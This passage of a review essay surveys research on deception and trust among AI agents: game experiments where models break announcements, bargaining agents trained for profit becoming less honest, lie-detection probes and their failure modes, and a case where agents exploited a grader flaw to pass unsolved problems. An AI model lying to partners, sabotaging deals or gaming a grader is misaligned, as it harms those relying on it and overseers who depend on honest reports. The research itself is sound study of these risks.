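- **An increase.** GPT's rate in the Volunteer's Dilemma rose from 10% to a peak of 38%, perhaps because the agents learned that someone else would usually volunteer.

Agents that became honest didn't always become cooperative. GPT agents in Public Goods learned to announce truthfully that they would contribute nothing, and their payoffs stayed close to 5, the amount each would get if nobody contributed.

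Claude agents in the same game did better. After making false promises in the first round, they gave each other the lowest possible trust rating. In the second round, most truthfully announced that they would contribute nothing. They then began promising contributions and mostly kept their word. By the tenth round, each was contributing about two of its five tokens, judging by their average payoff of 6.07, and their average trust rating had risen from 1.0 to 4.2. So agents can repair trust after everyone has lied, at least when they are copies of one model and know that their behavior is being compared with their past announcements.

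A trust rating can also be badly wrong about who cooperates. The Llama agents in the Diner's Dilemma announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones. They earned the best payoffs of the three models, yet their average rating of each other was 1.07, slightly below the average among the GPT agents, which promised cheap meals and ordered expensive ones. The scale may partly explain this, because its lowest score meant that a partner would "definitely defect/lie", which treats defecting and lying as the same thing.

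In El Farol, the Llama agents almost always announced that they would go to the bar and then stayed home, so everyone got 0. Two of them could have gone each time and earned 10 each.

### Planned lies and changed minds

When an agent broke its announcement, the announcement had already contradicted its private plan about 79% of the time. Shi and colleagues call these breaks premeditated. In the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, more than 90% of breaks were premeditated for all three models.

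It was below half in four cases: GPT in El Farol and the Volunteer's Dilemma, Claude in the Volunteer's Dilemma, and Llama in the Tragedy of the Commons. In these games, the best action depends on what the others do, so an agent may have a good reason to change its mind after hearing them. Suppose an agent sincerely announces that it will volunteer, and then two others announce the same. The first agent now expects to gain 1 by not volunteering. If it doesn't volunteer, it breaks its word, but its announcement wasn't deceptive.

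The private plans are uncertain evidence of the models' real intentions because, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, a plan is text that the model generates and may not reflect what drives its choice. The experiment may also have made planned lies more likely in two ways. The planning prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which suggests that the two could differ. The prompt also showed the agent its own plan before it acted, which made the plan easy to follow.

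Even so, agents sometimes planned to break a promise but then kept it. In 22% of Claude's decisions in El Farol, the agent announced one action while planning another, then did what it had announced.

### When different models meet

A model's honesty also depends on its partners. GPT agents broke 97% of their announcements in the Diner's Dilemma when they played only with copies of themselves. When a Claude agent replaced one of the five and announced first, the GPT agents' rate fell to 66%. A single GPT agent that announced first among four Claude agents broke 21% of its announcements. All of these agents kept ordering expensive meals and earning 2 each, so the greater honesty didn't increase their earnings.

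Llama agents did badly in mixed groups. A single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT agents averaged 0.82 per round, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and the Claude agents averaged 2.62. These gaps appeared in the first round and lasted all ten. The gaps were larger when the Llama agent announced last.

Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats an announcement as a commitment and adjusts its own action to it, while GPT and Claude treat it as non-binding. A Llama agent therefore orders a cheap meal when the others promise to do the same, and ends up paying for their expensive ones.

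This explanation doesn't fit the numbers very well. Judging by the payoffs, when the Llama agent announced first, the GPT and Claude agents ordered expensive meals almost every time, while the Llama agent ordered cheap ones about 31% of the time with GPT and 52% with Claude. But the GPT agents broke 79% of their announcements and the Claude agents only 14%. So Llama ordered cheap meals more often with the partners that had mostly told it, truthfully, that they would order expensive ones, and it would have earned more by believing them. In all-Llama groups, the agents also ordered cheap meals after everyone had announced expensive ones. Llama may lean towards cheap meals whatever anyone announces.

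Another result counts against simply labeling some models trusting and others cynical. When two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, the Llama agents scored 4.38 and the GPT agents scored 1.53.

Groups that cooperate well among themselves can be easy to exploit. Llama agents averaged 2.99 each in an all-Llama group, but four of them averaged only 1.95 each when joined by a Claude agent that announced first, and the Claude agent averaged 5.99. One agent can also do better than the others without hurting them. In El Farol, a single Claude agent averaged between 7 and 9 by going to the bar while four Llama agents stayed home, but they would have earned about 0 anyway.

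A developer can't predict such outcomes from tests in which a model plays only with copies of itself.

### Promises that the agents did not choose

The models in the one-shot companion study broke their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, but Shi and colleagues had assigned those announcements. In the prompt, they told each of nine models what it had supposedly announced and what the others had announced, then asked for its actual action.

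The 56.6% figure is lower than the 67% expected from an agent that ignored its assigned announcement. Such an agent would break it half the time in the three games with two actions, and five times in six in the three games with six actions. GPT-5-mini broke its announcements at almost exactly these rates in every game. The other models mostly broke between 54% and 68%, so the announcements seem to have had little influence on them. The exception was the small Qwen3-30B, which broke only 29%. It broke none in Public Goods, where keeping its word often meant giving up tokens.

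Breaking a promise isn't always harmful either. Suppose three agents share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. One agent announces a catch of 2 and the other two announce 4 each. If everyone keeps their word, they catch 10 and all get nothing. If the first agent catches 1 instead, the lake survives and everyone gains.

The study therefore sorted breaks into the four types described earlier, and measured how often models made each type of break when it was possible:

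| Type of break | Effect if the others do as announced | How often models took the chance |
|---|---|---|
| Win-win | The agent gains and the group doesn't lose | 72.9% |
| Selfish | The agent gains and the group loses | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | The agent doesn't gain but the group does | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Neither gains | 19.3% |

The models were about twice as likely to take a chance to break a promise when the break was win-win as when it was selfish. Part of this difference arises because the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods offer no win-win breaks. Models also differed a lot in whether their lies hurt others. In three-player Public Goods, GPT-5 broke its announcement selfishly in 83% of scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 42%.

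Shi and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements. In about half of the cases, the agent never mentioned the announcement in its reasoning. The agent openly discussed breaking the announcement or used it strategically in only 16% of cases. This share was 40% for Qwen3-235B, 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3% for GPT-5-mini.

This seems to contradict the ten-round experiment, in which most breaks were premeditated. The difference probably comes from the designs. An agent that must write down both a plan and an announcement will naturally compare them, while one that is only told it "announced" something has little reason to mention it. Neither study shows how often an agent would plan a lie if nothing prompted it to write a plan.

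### When a lie can work

If agents lie to gain something, they should lie less when a lie can't affect the outcome. Taylor and Bergen (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?* with eight older models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. In the main game, two players each choose A or B. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. The model chose first, then sent the other player a message in its own words before that player chose. Nobody told the model to lie. Each model played each version of the game 144 times.

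| Version | Messages that contradicted the model's choice, average of eight models |
|---|---|
| Main game | 19% |
| The other player has already chosen | 4% |
| All payoffs are 0 | 6% |
| Stag hunt | 15% |
| Main game, with a reminder that lying is morally wrong | 9% |

The models lied much less when the message came too late to matter or when nothing was at stake. But they lied almost as often in the stag hunt as in the main game, even though both players in a stag hunt do best by coordinating. Some of these lies would have hurt the liar.

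The moral reminder halved the rate, but its effect varied by model. GPT-4 Turbo's lies fell from 23 to none, while Llama 3 70B's fell only from 71 to 58. In sender experiments by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, telling models to be honest made almost no difference, perhaps because they were already revealing most of what they knew.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite instruction on twenty GPT-5-mini agents, which built up industry and military forces for up to 40 turns. An agent could attack a neighbour and seize its industry. Industry and armies used up a shared biosphere, and everyone lost if it ran out. The prompt falsely told the agents that green industry could restore the biosphere.

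In some runs, the agents could declare whom they would attack next. They made false declarations even when the prompt didn't mention lying. When the prompt allowed lying, they lied more, but mainly by bluffing and misdirecting each other and less by betraying a neighbour. Permission to lie increased the number of attacks, but it also raised the share of agents that survived. That share rose from 26% to 40% when agents couldn't see how truthful their neighbours had been, and from 32% to 47% when they could. Some of the bluffs may have deterred attacks, although the experiment doesn't establish this.

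Declarations had mixed effects. With them, the biosphere ran out in 7% of runs instead of 40%, but the average share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%, and attacks rose from 303 to 334 per run. Bhandary and colleagues conclude that the declarations reorganised the conflict rather than suppressing it. Lorè and colleagues had more encouraging results. Their small models cooperated more when they could exchange messages, but agents in those games had nothing to gain by using a message to choose a victim.

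The agents lied less and used up the biosphere more slowly when the prompt showed its current level every turn. A trick that only helps an agent against a neighbour may be less useful when the agent can see that everyone is about to lose. All of this comes from one small model in one complicated game, so it is weak evidence about agents in general.

### Lying about a price

Agents that trade can also mislead each other about what they know. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had buyers and sellers bargain over groceries. Each seller privately knew the lowest price it would accept, and each buyer the highest it would pay. For up to six rounds, both simultaneously sent a message and named a price. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint.

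In some bargains, only one side knew the other's limit. An AI judge rated how honest the informed side was about its own limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness at its own expense. A score of 2 meant withholding information without misleading. All five models scored between 1.0 and 1.3, meaning their statements were typically misleading but technically true. In one bargain, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that would have accepted $1.29 presented $1.95 as a "fair price". The uninformed side was fairly trusting, scoring between 2.2 and 2.7 on a similar scale for credulity.

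Yet the uninformed side did better, taking between 58% and 70% of the available gain. It didn't know how far it could push, so in about two-thirds of bargains it opened with a price beyond the other side's limit. The informed side opened more modestly and conceded more, perhaps because it knew that a deal was possible and settled for one. Misleading messages didn't make up for this. When GPT-5.2 agents could exchange only prices, the informed seller did better than with messages, and the informed buyer did about the same.

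The results changed when the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to bargain for profit. Its reward was its share of the available gain, or zero if there was no deal. The reward included no term for honesty or deception.

Training an agent as a buyer lowered the average price by 45% of the available gain when the buyer was the informed side. For the folding bike in the first section, with $40 to divide, that would be $18. Training an agent as a seller raised the average price by 35% or 47% of the gain, depending on the training method. In the second case, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so an untrained buyer typically lost money by agreeing. Honesty fell by 0.35 points for the trained buyer and by up to 0.72 points for the trained seller.

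The trained buyer's advantage came mostly from its messages, since the advantage almost disappeared when the researchers removed them. Without messages, the trained seller still got high prices but closed only 2.5% of its deals, compared with 63% with messages. Training therefore seems to have taught the model to benefit from messages, which the untrained models had mostly failed to do.

Training both sides together didn't cancel out these effects. When one model learned both roles by bargaining against itself, it reached fewer deals, and the total gain fell by up to 14% of what was available. Sellers became less honest and buyers slightly more trusting. Prices shifted in the sellers' favour, but the buyers could lose more than the sellers gained. For example, when only the buyer knew the seller's limit, one training method raised the sellers' average payoff by 15% of the available gain and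 lowered the buyers' by 22%.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained only this model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so larger models may respond differently. The honesty scores also depend on the judge. A second AI judge ranked the experiments in nearly the same order but gave different scores, and humans checked only twenty bargains. The prices don't depend on a judge, so the finding that ignorance helped is more reliable than the exact honesty scores.

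### Do better reasoners lie more?

There is only thin evidence for Taylor and Bergen's conclusion that models with better reasoning ability tend to deceive more. Across the seven models whose scores on a maths test can be compared, the correlation between that score and the rate of lying in the main game is about 0.5, which could easily be chance with so few models. Llama 3 70B lied the most by far, in 49% of games, but two of the other models had higher maths scores.

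Newer models don't show a consistent trend:

- In the ten-round experiment, Llama-4-Maverick broke 64% of its announcements on average across the six games, GPT-5.2 broke 48% and Claude Opus 4.6 broke 33%. Llama is the weakest of the three, so this points the other way.
- In the one-shot study, larger models often broke more announcements than smaller ones from the same family. Qwen3-235B broke 57% and Qwen3-30B broke 29%, while GPT-5 broke 64% and GPT-5-nano 56%. But the models hadn't chosen these announcements, so this may only show that larger models are better at ignoring irrelevant text when they maximise a payoff.
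- In the bargaining study, Claude Opus 4.7 was less honest than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.5 and the far smaller Qwen3.5-9B received practically the same honesty score from the main judge.

Taylor and Bergen also asked whether stronger reasoners adjust their lying more according to whether it can help them, and this narrower claim may hold up better. In the same seven models, the maths score correlates somewhat more strongly, at about 0.7, with the drop in lying when the message came too late to help. In the ten-round Public Goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 largely stopped lying once nobody believed them, while Llama-4-Maverick carried on. But GPT-5.2 carried on lying in the Diner's Dilemma.

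If stronger models do lie mainly when lying works, their honesty in tests where lying is useless is weak evidence of how honest they will be with a partner who is ready to believe them.

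## Can AI agents tell honest partners from deceptive ones?

Suppose 5% of agents are deceivers, and an agent has a test that catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of honest agents. Among 1,000 partners, the test flags 45 of the 50 deceivers and 95 of the 950 honest agents. So only 45 of the 140 flagged partners, or about 32%, are deceivers. The test is much better at clearing partners, since only 5 of the 860 it doesn't flag are deceivers.

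Whether an agent should refuse a partner flagged as deceptive depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with conditional promises and G = 3, cooperating is worthwhile up to a 67% risk of deception, so the agent should cooperate despite the flag. In the stag hunt, the limit is 12.5%, so it should hunt rabbits.

Refusing flagged partners can leave honest hunters worse off than if they had no test. If they all ignore the test and hunt stag, they average 8.55. If one hunter starts using the test, it averages 8.77. But if every honest hunter uses it, and their mistakes are independent, they average 7.99, because honest partners who wrongly flag a hunter leave that hunter to hunt stag alone. Aumann's objection implies that those partners have no reason to warn the hunter first.

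A flag is often more useful as a reason to test a partner again than as proof of deception. If a second test were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, about 81% of the partners flagged twice would be deceivers. A second test that makes the same mistakes as the first adds no information.

### Judging by words alone

An accurate test for deception would be hard to build from messages alone. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), language models correctly judged whether statements were true or deceptive 54.6% of the time. If half of the statements were lies, that accuracy and the models' tendency to answer "true" imply that they labeled about 46% of lies and 37% of truths as deceptive. If 5% of agents are deceivers, a "deceptive" label from such a judge would raise the probability that an agent is a deceiver from 5% to only about 6%.

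The models were no more accurate when they were more suspicious. They judged from 32% to 88% of statements to be true, depending on which psychological theory of deception guided them, but their accuracy stayed between 51% and 59%.

Lies by language models may be harder to spot than lies by people. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) compared transcripts of Mafia, a party game in which a few players secretly work against the rest. A model that read the transcripts identified the secret players less accurately when they were language models than when they were people, though it beat chance in both cases. The language models also wrote more, and the longer transcripts may have made the secret players harder to identify.

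### Comparing sources

An agent can do better if it has several accounts of the same facts to compare. In August 2026, Anthropic tested this with a listener that made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't see. Four scouts reported on overlapping parts of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but the lies would eventually contradict the honest reports.

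Anthropic compared the listeners with two simple rules. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, even when they conflict. "Learn who lies" drops a scout as soon as two others have contradicted it. Newer models closed more of the gap between blind trust and perfect detection, and their ranking was the same in all four scenarios. As lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell as low as 62%.

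In a second experiment, the risk was that agents would put too little trust in information that only one of them reported. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also held private facts that should have been enough to show which option was right. After a discussion, each agent voted.

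Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Distrust may not explain all of these failures. People in groups often don't mention what only they know, or don't press it once the others agree. Anthropic sees its results as matching that pattern.

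Making agents generally more or less trusting can't fix both problems. Suppose three scouts report that the north road is clear and one reports that it is blocked. A listener that sides with the majority will usually be right. Now suppose three members of a hiring group favour a candidate because of the same CV, but the fourth knows that the candidate invented a job on it. Here the majority is wrong. A listener that gives more weight to dissenters will do better in the hiring group and worse with the scouts.

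The listener needs to consider whether anyone else could have observed what the dissenter describes. The lying scout contradicts others who saw the same road, whereas the fourth group member adds a fact that nobody else had. So an agent should distrust sources that independent witnesses contradict, but not dismiss a claim just because only one source could know it. A careful deceiver can exploit this rule by lying only about things that nobody else has seen.

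### The cost of doubting an honest partner

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) shows how much agents can lose through misplaced doubt. Four agents each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth 2 points to an agent alone or 1 point each to two agents that share it. An agent that chooses the fourth, a "death room", loses a point. One agent knows which room that is, but the others don't know that anyone has been told.

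In 79 of 392 runs, the informed agent gave the other three some form of honest warning or steered them away from the death room. Of the agents that openly doubted this guidance, 44% entered the death room, compared with 21% of those that expressed no doubt. Some doubt was reasonable, because an agent could give a false warning to keep a food room for itself.

When the researchers told all the agents that one of the four knew which room was the death room, without identifying that agent, the share of honest runs in which any agent entered it fell from 88% to 0.4%. With this announcement, six of the eight models also deceived much less often when they were the informed agent. Casey and colleagues suspect this was because the other agents pressed the informed one to identify itself.

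Whether agents believed a warning also depended on how it was written. The researchers used two methods to make a smaller model honest. One led it to write longer warnings, which 4% of listeners doubted, while the other led it to write one-line warnings, which 37% doubted. Length is a poor guide to honesty, because a deceiver can also write long warnings.

Checking a claim is more reliable than judging its style. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated AI customers claiming refunds and other entitlements from company agents that had a financial reason to refuse. The customer could look up the company's policy, but the more it trusted the company's agent, the less readily it checked.

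The eleven models that lied often enough to compare did so about 38% of the time without being told to, regardless of how much the customer trusted them at first. Customers with low trust caught 72% of these lies, compared with 32% for customers with high trust. The researchers designed the trusting customers to check less, so the size of this difference is weak evidence about real customers. Still, the result suggests that the fairly trusting bargainers in the previous section would have caught more lies if they could have looked things up.

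### Identifying a saboteur without gaining from it

Even an agent that correctly identifies a deceiver may not benefit. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated twenty projects in a row. Each deal settled five issues, such as budget and location, and needed four of the five votes. Each agent privately scored the options and had a minimum total that it should accept. One agent's secret goal was to make every negotiation fail while sounding like an ordinary negotiator. Every project had deals that all four honest agents could accept, so they never needed the saboteur's vote.

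After each negotiation, the agents rated one another's trustworthiness from the public record of proposals, votes and stated reasons. Only the ratings carried over to the next project. By the fifth project, in the setting with two hard bargainers, who hold out for more than their minimum, the honest agents rated the saboteur below everyone else in 82.5% to 100% of assessments.

The table shows how often the agents reached a deal when they chose their own rating criteria. In the last row, they also received instructions for using the ratings when proposing and voting.

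| | Grok 4.1 Fast, two hard bargainers | Grok 4.1 Fast, one hard bargainer | Gemini 2.5 Flash, two hard bargainers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, one hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ratings | 41.5% | 45.5% | 47.0% | 36.5% |
| Ratings only | 46.5% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 48.5% |
| Ratings and instructions | 53.5% | 68.5% | 47.0% | 52.5% |

Ratings alone did not produce a statistically significant gain with any of the three rating methods. Ratings combined with instructions raised Grok's rate by up to 23 percentage points compared with no ratings.

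The voting rule explains much of this. A deal can pass with one rejection, but the saboteur will almost always reject it, so the deal needs every honest agent's vote. Yet in many failed negotiations, a hard bargainer rejected a deal that all the honest agents could have accepted. With two hard bargainers, this happened in about 90% of Gemini's failures and up to 48% of Grok's. The bargainer usually knew who the saboteur was, but it rarely recognised in its private reasoning (0.8% of cases) that its own vote was decisive. Some bargainers concluded that the deal would fail whatever they did.

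Sarker and colleagues tested whether the instructions helped only by improving the ratings. They gave Grok the ratings that agents had formed without instructions, then added the instructions. With one hard bargainer, the agreement rate rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points, depending on the rating method. The instructions helped much less when every rating was the same, so the agents needed both accurate ratings and advice on using them.

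Without that advice, the agents mainly used their suspicion to reject the saboteur's proposals. They would have gained more by accepting reasonable offers from the agents they trusted. Gemini often ignored its ratings even with instructions, which may be why its more accurate ratings helped it less.

### Reading deception from inside a model

Researchers can inspect a language model's internal states more closely than a person's thoughts. As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. Researchers can record the activations while a model lies and while it answers honestly, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. They often score a probe by how likely it is to rank a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

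Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, tested whether false promises can be detected. Copies of Google's small Gemma 3 12B model played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, some with instructions to deceive. A probe on a deceptive agent's activations scored 1.00 at separating the promises to cooperate that it meant to keep from those it meant to break. A classifier that saw only the message scored 0.65, and one that read the agent's private reasoning scored 0.50.

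This result is less impressive than it sounds, partly because the agent meant to keep only 25 of the promises. The researchers also recorded the activations just as the agent declared its action, so the probe may have detected the decision to defect rather than an earlier intention to mislead. A partner warned at that point would have almost no time to react.

Probes also do much worse on kinds of lie they weren't trained on. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes on four large models instructed to deceive. With full access to the models' layers, the probes scored 0.99 on new examples of the same kind of lie but averaged 0.67 on other kinds. On two of the models, they did no better than chance when the lie was choosing a different answer under pressure. Training on more examples of the original kind often made the probes slightly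 worse at detecting the others.

Lies that a model has learned in training are another weak point. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared four detectors, scoring each by its average accuracy on lies and honest answers:

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the activations during an answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the activations when the model answers "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
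| Classifier using the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The fourth detector, another language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on models trained to lie, partly because the researchers had kept only cases in which the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning. In the experiment by Tirapongprasert and colleagues, the private reasoning did not help.

The "Did you lie?" probe would get its score of 0.65 if it caught 65% of trained deceivers and wrongly flagged 35% of honest agents. At those rates, if 5% of agents were deceivers, only about 9% of the agents it flagged would be deceivers.

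A question can sometimes expose a lie without access to the model's internals. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to assume that its user was a woman but to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked directly, the model said it had no information about their gender. But when asked to translate a first-person story about a trip to a bakery into French, the model used feminine word forms. The translation is inconsistent with the denial, but an outsider would think to ask for it only if they already suspected the hidden belief.

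### Why probes fail

Probes may fail because they detect something that merely tends to accompany honesty. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes, and each failed at least one test. In one test, the instructions asked for an answer in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the correct answer, "(13)", broke this rule and the false answer, "[11]", followed it. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, nearly all the earlier probes rated the false answers as more truthful, apparently because they had learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions.

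A probe that confuses obedience with honesty would be dangerous in a market, because it might classify an agent as honest when the agent is lying to buyers on its operator's instructions.

The researchers then trained a new probe on examples in which the model had to give a false answer to follow its instructions. It scored 1.00 on all three tests of this kind. It scored 0.98 when the model was told to play characters, such as a flat-earther, and the answers included both truths and falsehoods. The result with the characters is more encouraging, because the researchers designed the training data to remove the confusions that the three tests measure. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that other confusions remain.

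### Who could use a probe on a partner?

Usually only the company that runs a model can see its activations. Goyal and colleagues note that companies resist giving outsiders such access because it could expose trade secrets and private information. After the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and couldn't query the main model involved. An agent making an everyday purchase can expect even less access to the seller's model.

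Outsiders can detect some lies from text alone if they have enough examples. Goyal and colleagues' text-only classifiers scored between 0.78 and 0.91 on the familiar kind of lie, depending on the model. But they trained each classifier on labelled lies from the same model it would judge, and a new trading partner is unlikely to have such examples.

Another option is for the deceiver's own developer to run the probe and share the result, but then the partner must trust the developer. In a separate experiment with small classifiers, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer that sometimes passed off its model's response to one input as the response to another. An auditor who saw only the model's final prediction couldn't detect the switch at all. Access to the internal layers raised the average score to only about 0.7. (An agent that can run a copy of its partner is in a stronger position,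 which a later section takes up.)

### Reports from other agents

Agents can also learn about deceivers from one another. In September 2026, six Google DeepMind researchers published a case study of 100 agents trying to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that the agents all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and had instructions to collaborate and not to cheat. They could use a public board, direct messages and a shared library, which received every submission that passed the automatic grader.

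In the first hour, the agents genuinely solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader that let agents pass without a real proof. The trick spread through the library, and within 27 minutes no unsolved problems were left. 14% of the agents cheated, while about a quarter audited others' work, boycotted it or filed complaints.

So agents sometimes report cheating by copies of themselves, even though copies tend to share mistakes. But this evidence comes from a single run with one model, and we don't know how many of the complaints were justified. When most agents are honest, even a low rate of false accusations could produce more wrong reports than right ones.

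The shared library also made cheating unusually easy to expose, because every agent could read the others' submissions. But when an agent breaks a promise made in private, the victim may be the only other agent that knows, and any agent it warns has to decide whether to believe the accusation.

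## Can reputation make strangers trustworthy?

An agent that cheats a stranger and moves on escapes the retaliation that keeps fixed partners honest. Cheating can still harm the cheater if the victim's experience changes how other agents treat it.

### Punishment without records

Cooperation may be possible even when agents don't know who cheated. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, gives an example of a community that keeps cooperating although each agent knows only its own experience. Pei (2023) sets out the strategy in *Lecture 16*. In every round, all the agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs, and none can recognise a past partner. Each agent cooperates until either player defects in one of its games, then always defects.

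One defection therefore spreads through the community. The victim defects against its next partner, that partner defects against the next, and in a community of 100 almost everyone is defecting after about nine rounds. The first defector then gets 1 per round instead of 3.

With G = 3, two fixed partners can cooperate if δ is at least 1/3. A community of four needs a δ of about 0.54, and a community of 100 needs about 0.83, because a cheat in a larger community can exploit several more partners before defection spreads back to it.

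The threat isn't always credible. Suppose δ is 0.99 and one of the 100 agents has just suffered the first defection. If it defects in the next round, it gains 1 but brings the general collapse forward by about 0.4 rounds and so loses about 1.2. It does better to keep cooperating. Kandori's strategy avoids this problem if an agent loses a great deal by cooperating with a defector, since it is then too risky to cooperate with a partner who may defect. Pei points out that this loss has to be implausibly large in a big community, and that a single accidental defection ends cooperation for everyone.

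*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) makes the punishment milder. After each round, all the agents see the same random number, and if it is high enough they all go back to cooperating. These amnesties must be rare enough that the punishment still deters cheating, but common enough that an agent loses little by passing the punishment on. In the community of 100 with δ = 0.99, an amnesty after about 16% of rounds meets both conditions, so a punishment lasts about six rounds on average. With these amnesties, cooperation also survives small amounts of noise.

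Cooperation among anonymous strangers can break down when some of them are deceivers. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, study communities in which some players always take the same action. Cooperation in the anonymous Prisoner's Dilemma is impossible if the number of such players is uncertain in a suitably smooth way. Roughly, a selfish agent that defects looks like one more deceiver among an unknown number, so its defection barely changes what the others do.

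Recognising individuals doesn't always help. In *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) find that a large population can't sustain voluntary contributions to a public good when some members never contribute, even if it can pay the members who contribute.

### What a record has to show

Kandori's second result is more encouraging. Selfish agents can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, and the community updates the labels systematically. Helping those who have helped others is known as indirect reciprocity.

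In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out when reputation can sustain cooperation between strangers in a donation game. In each encounter, a donor can give a recipient a benefit larger than the donor's own cost. No pair meets twice, and the agents swap roles between rounds. If everyone can see the full history, selfish agents can sustain cooperation when δ is at least the cost divided by the benefit. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of G, this is again Gδ ≥ 1.

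The simplest record is the image score that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed in 1998, which rises when an agent helps and falls when it refuses. But if donors help only agents that helped last time, a donor that refuses to help a known cheat saves 1 now and loses G the next time it needs help, because its own record shows a refusal. If Gδ is above 1, the donor does better to help the cheat. An agent with enough at stake in its score to cooperate will therefore help cheats rather than punish them.

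The record therefore has to show whom an agent refused. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, describe how theorists moved from image scoring, which is unstable, to a set of more robust rules called the leading eight. Two of these are simple standing and stern judging:

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good agent | Good | Good | Good |
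| Refuses a good agent | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad agent | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a bad agent | Bad | Good | Good |

Both rules let an agent refuse a cheat without harming its own name. But they work only if observers agree about who is bad.

Suppose every agent watches every encounter, forms its own opinions by stern judging, and misreads 1% of actions. Two observers who disagree about the recipient will draw opposite conclusions about the donor, whatever the donor does. Let d be the share of agents about whom two observers disagree, and m the chance that exactly one of them misreads an action, which is about 2%. After each new encounter, the disagreement becomes:

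d(1 − m) + (1 − d)m

This moves d towards 1/2 for any m above zero. Observers who start in full agreement disagree about a quarter of agents after judging each agent 17 times, and eventually disagree about half, as they would by chance. Simple standing is more forgiving. A donor that helps looks good to both observers, so disagreement spreads only through refusals.

With a shared record, agents don't have to rely on private opinions that can diverge. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes one called Cairn, a log that agents can add to but not alter. An agent checks the record of a tool, service or other agent before using it and posts a rating afterwards. But a false rating also reaches every agent that checks that record.

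### New names

An agent that can freely change its name can abandon a bad record. It can then gain 1 by cheating in every round and still look like an innocent newcomer each time.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) show that much cooperation can still emerge if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players. Suppose an agent has to cooperate in its first round under any name while its established partner defects. An agent that cheats and renames itself gains 1, then gets 0 instead of 3 in the next round. With G = 3, cheating is therefore not worthwhile if 3δ ≥ 1, the same condition as with a fixed partner.

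These dues apply to honest newcomers too. Each such meeting yields 4 in total (0 for the newcomer and 4 for its partner), whereas mutual cooperation would have yielded 6. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation than this one, which rules out simply trusting newcomers until they misbehave. Their proof assumes a large community whose members have finite lives, can change their names and occasionally make mistakes.

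Suspicion of newcomers is also reasonable, because deceivers are more common among them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents are deceivers that cheat and change their names every round. If honest agents stay for ten rounds on average, about 95 of the 950 honest agents are new at any time. Deceivers are then 5% of all agents but 34% of those with new names. This share is above the 12.5% limit for the stag hunt but below the 67% limit for conditional promises in the Prisoner's Dilemma with G = 3.

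The seminar slides *Cheap Pseudonyms* list two other remedies, charging for names and having users commit to one name. An agent that cheats and returns under a new name pays the fee one round later, so the fee deters cheating if it is at least 1/δ, or about 1.11 when δ = 0.9. Unlike dues, the fee need not destroy value, because someone else receives the money.

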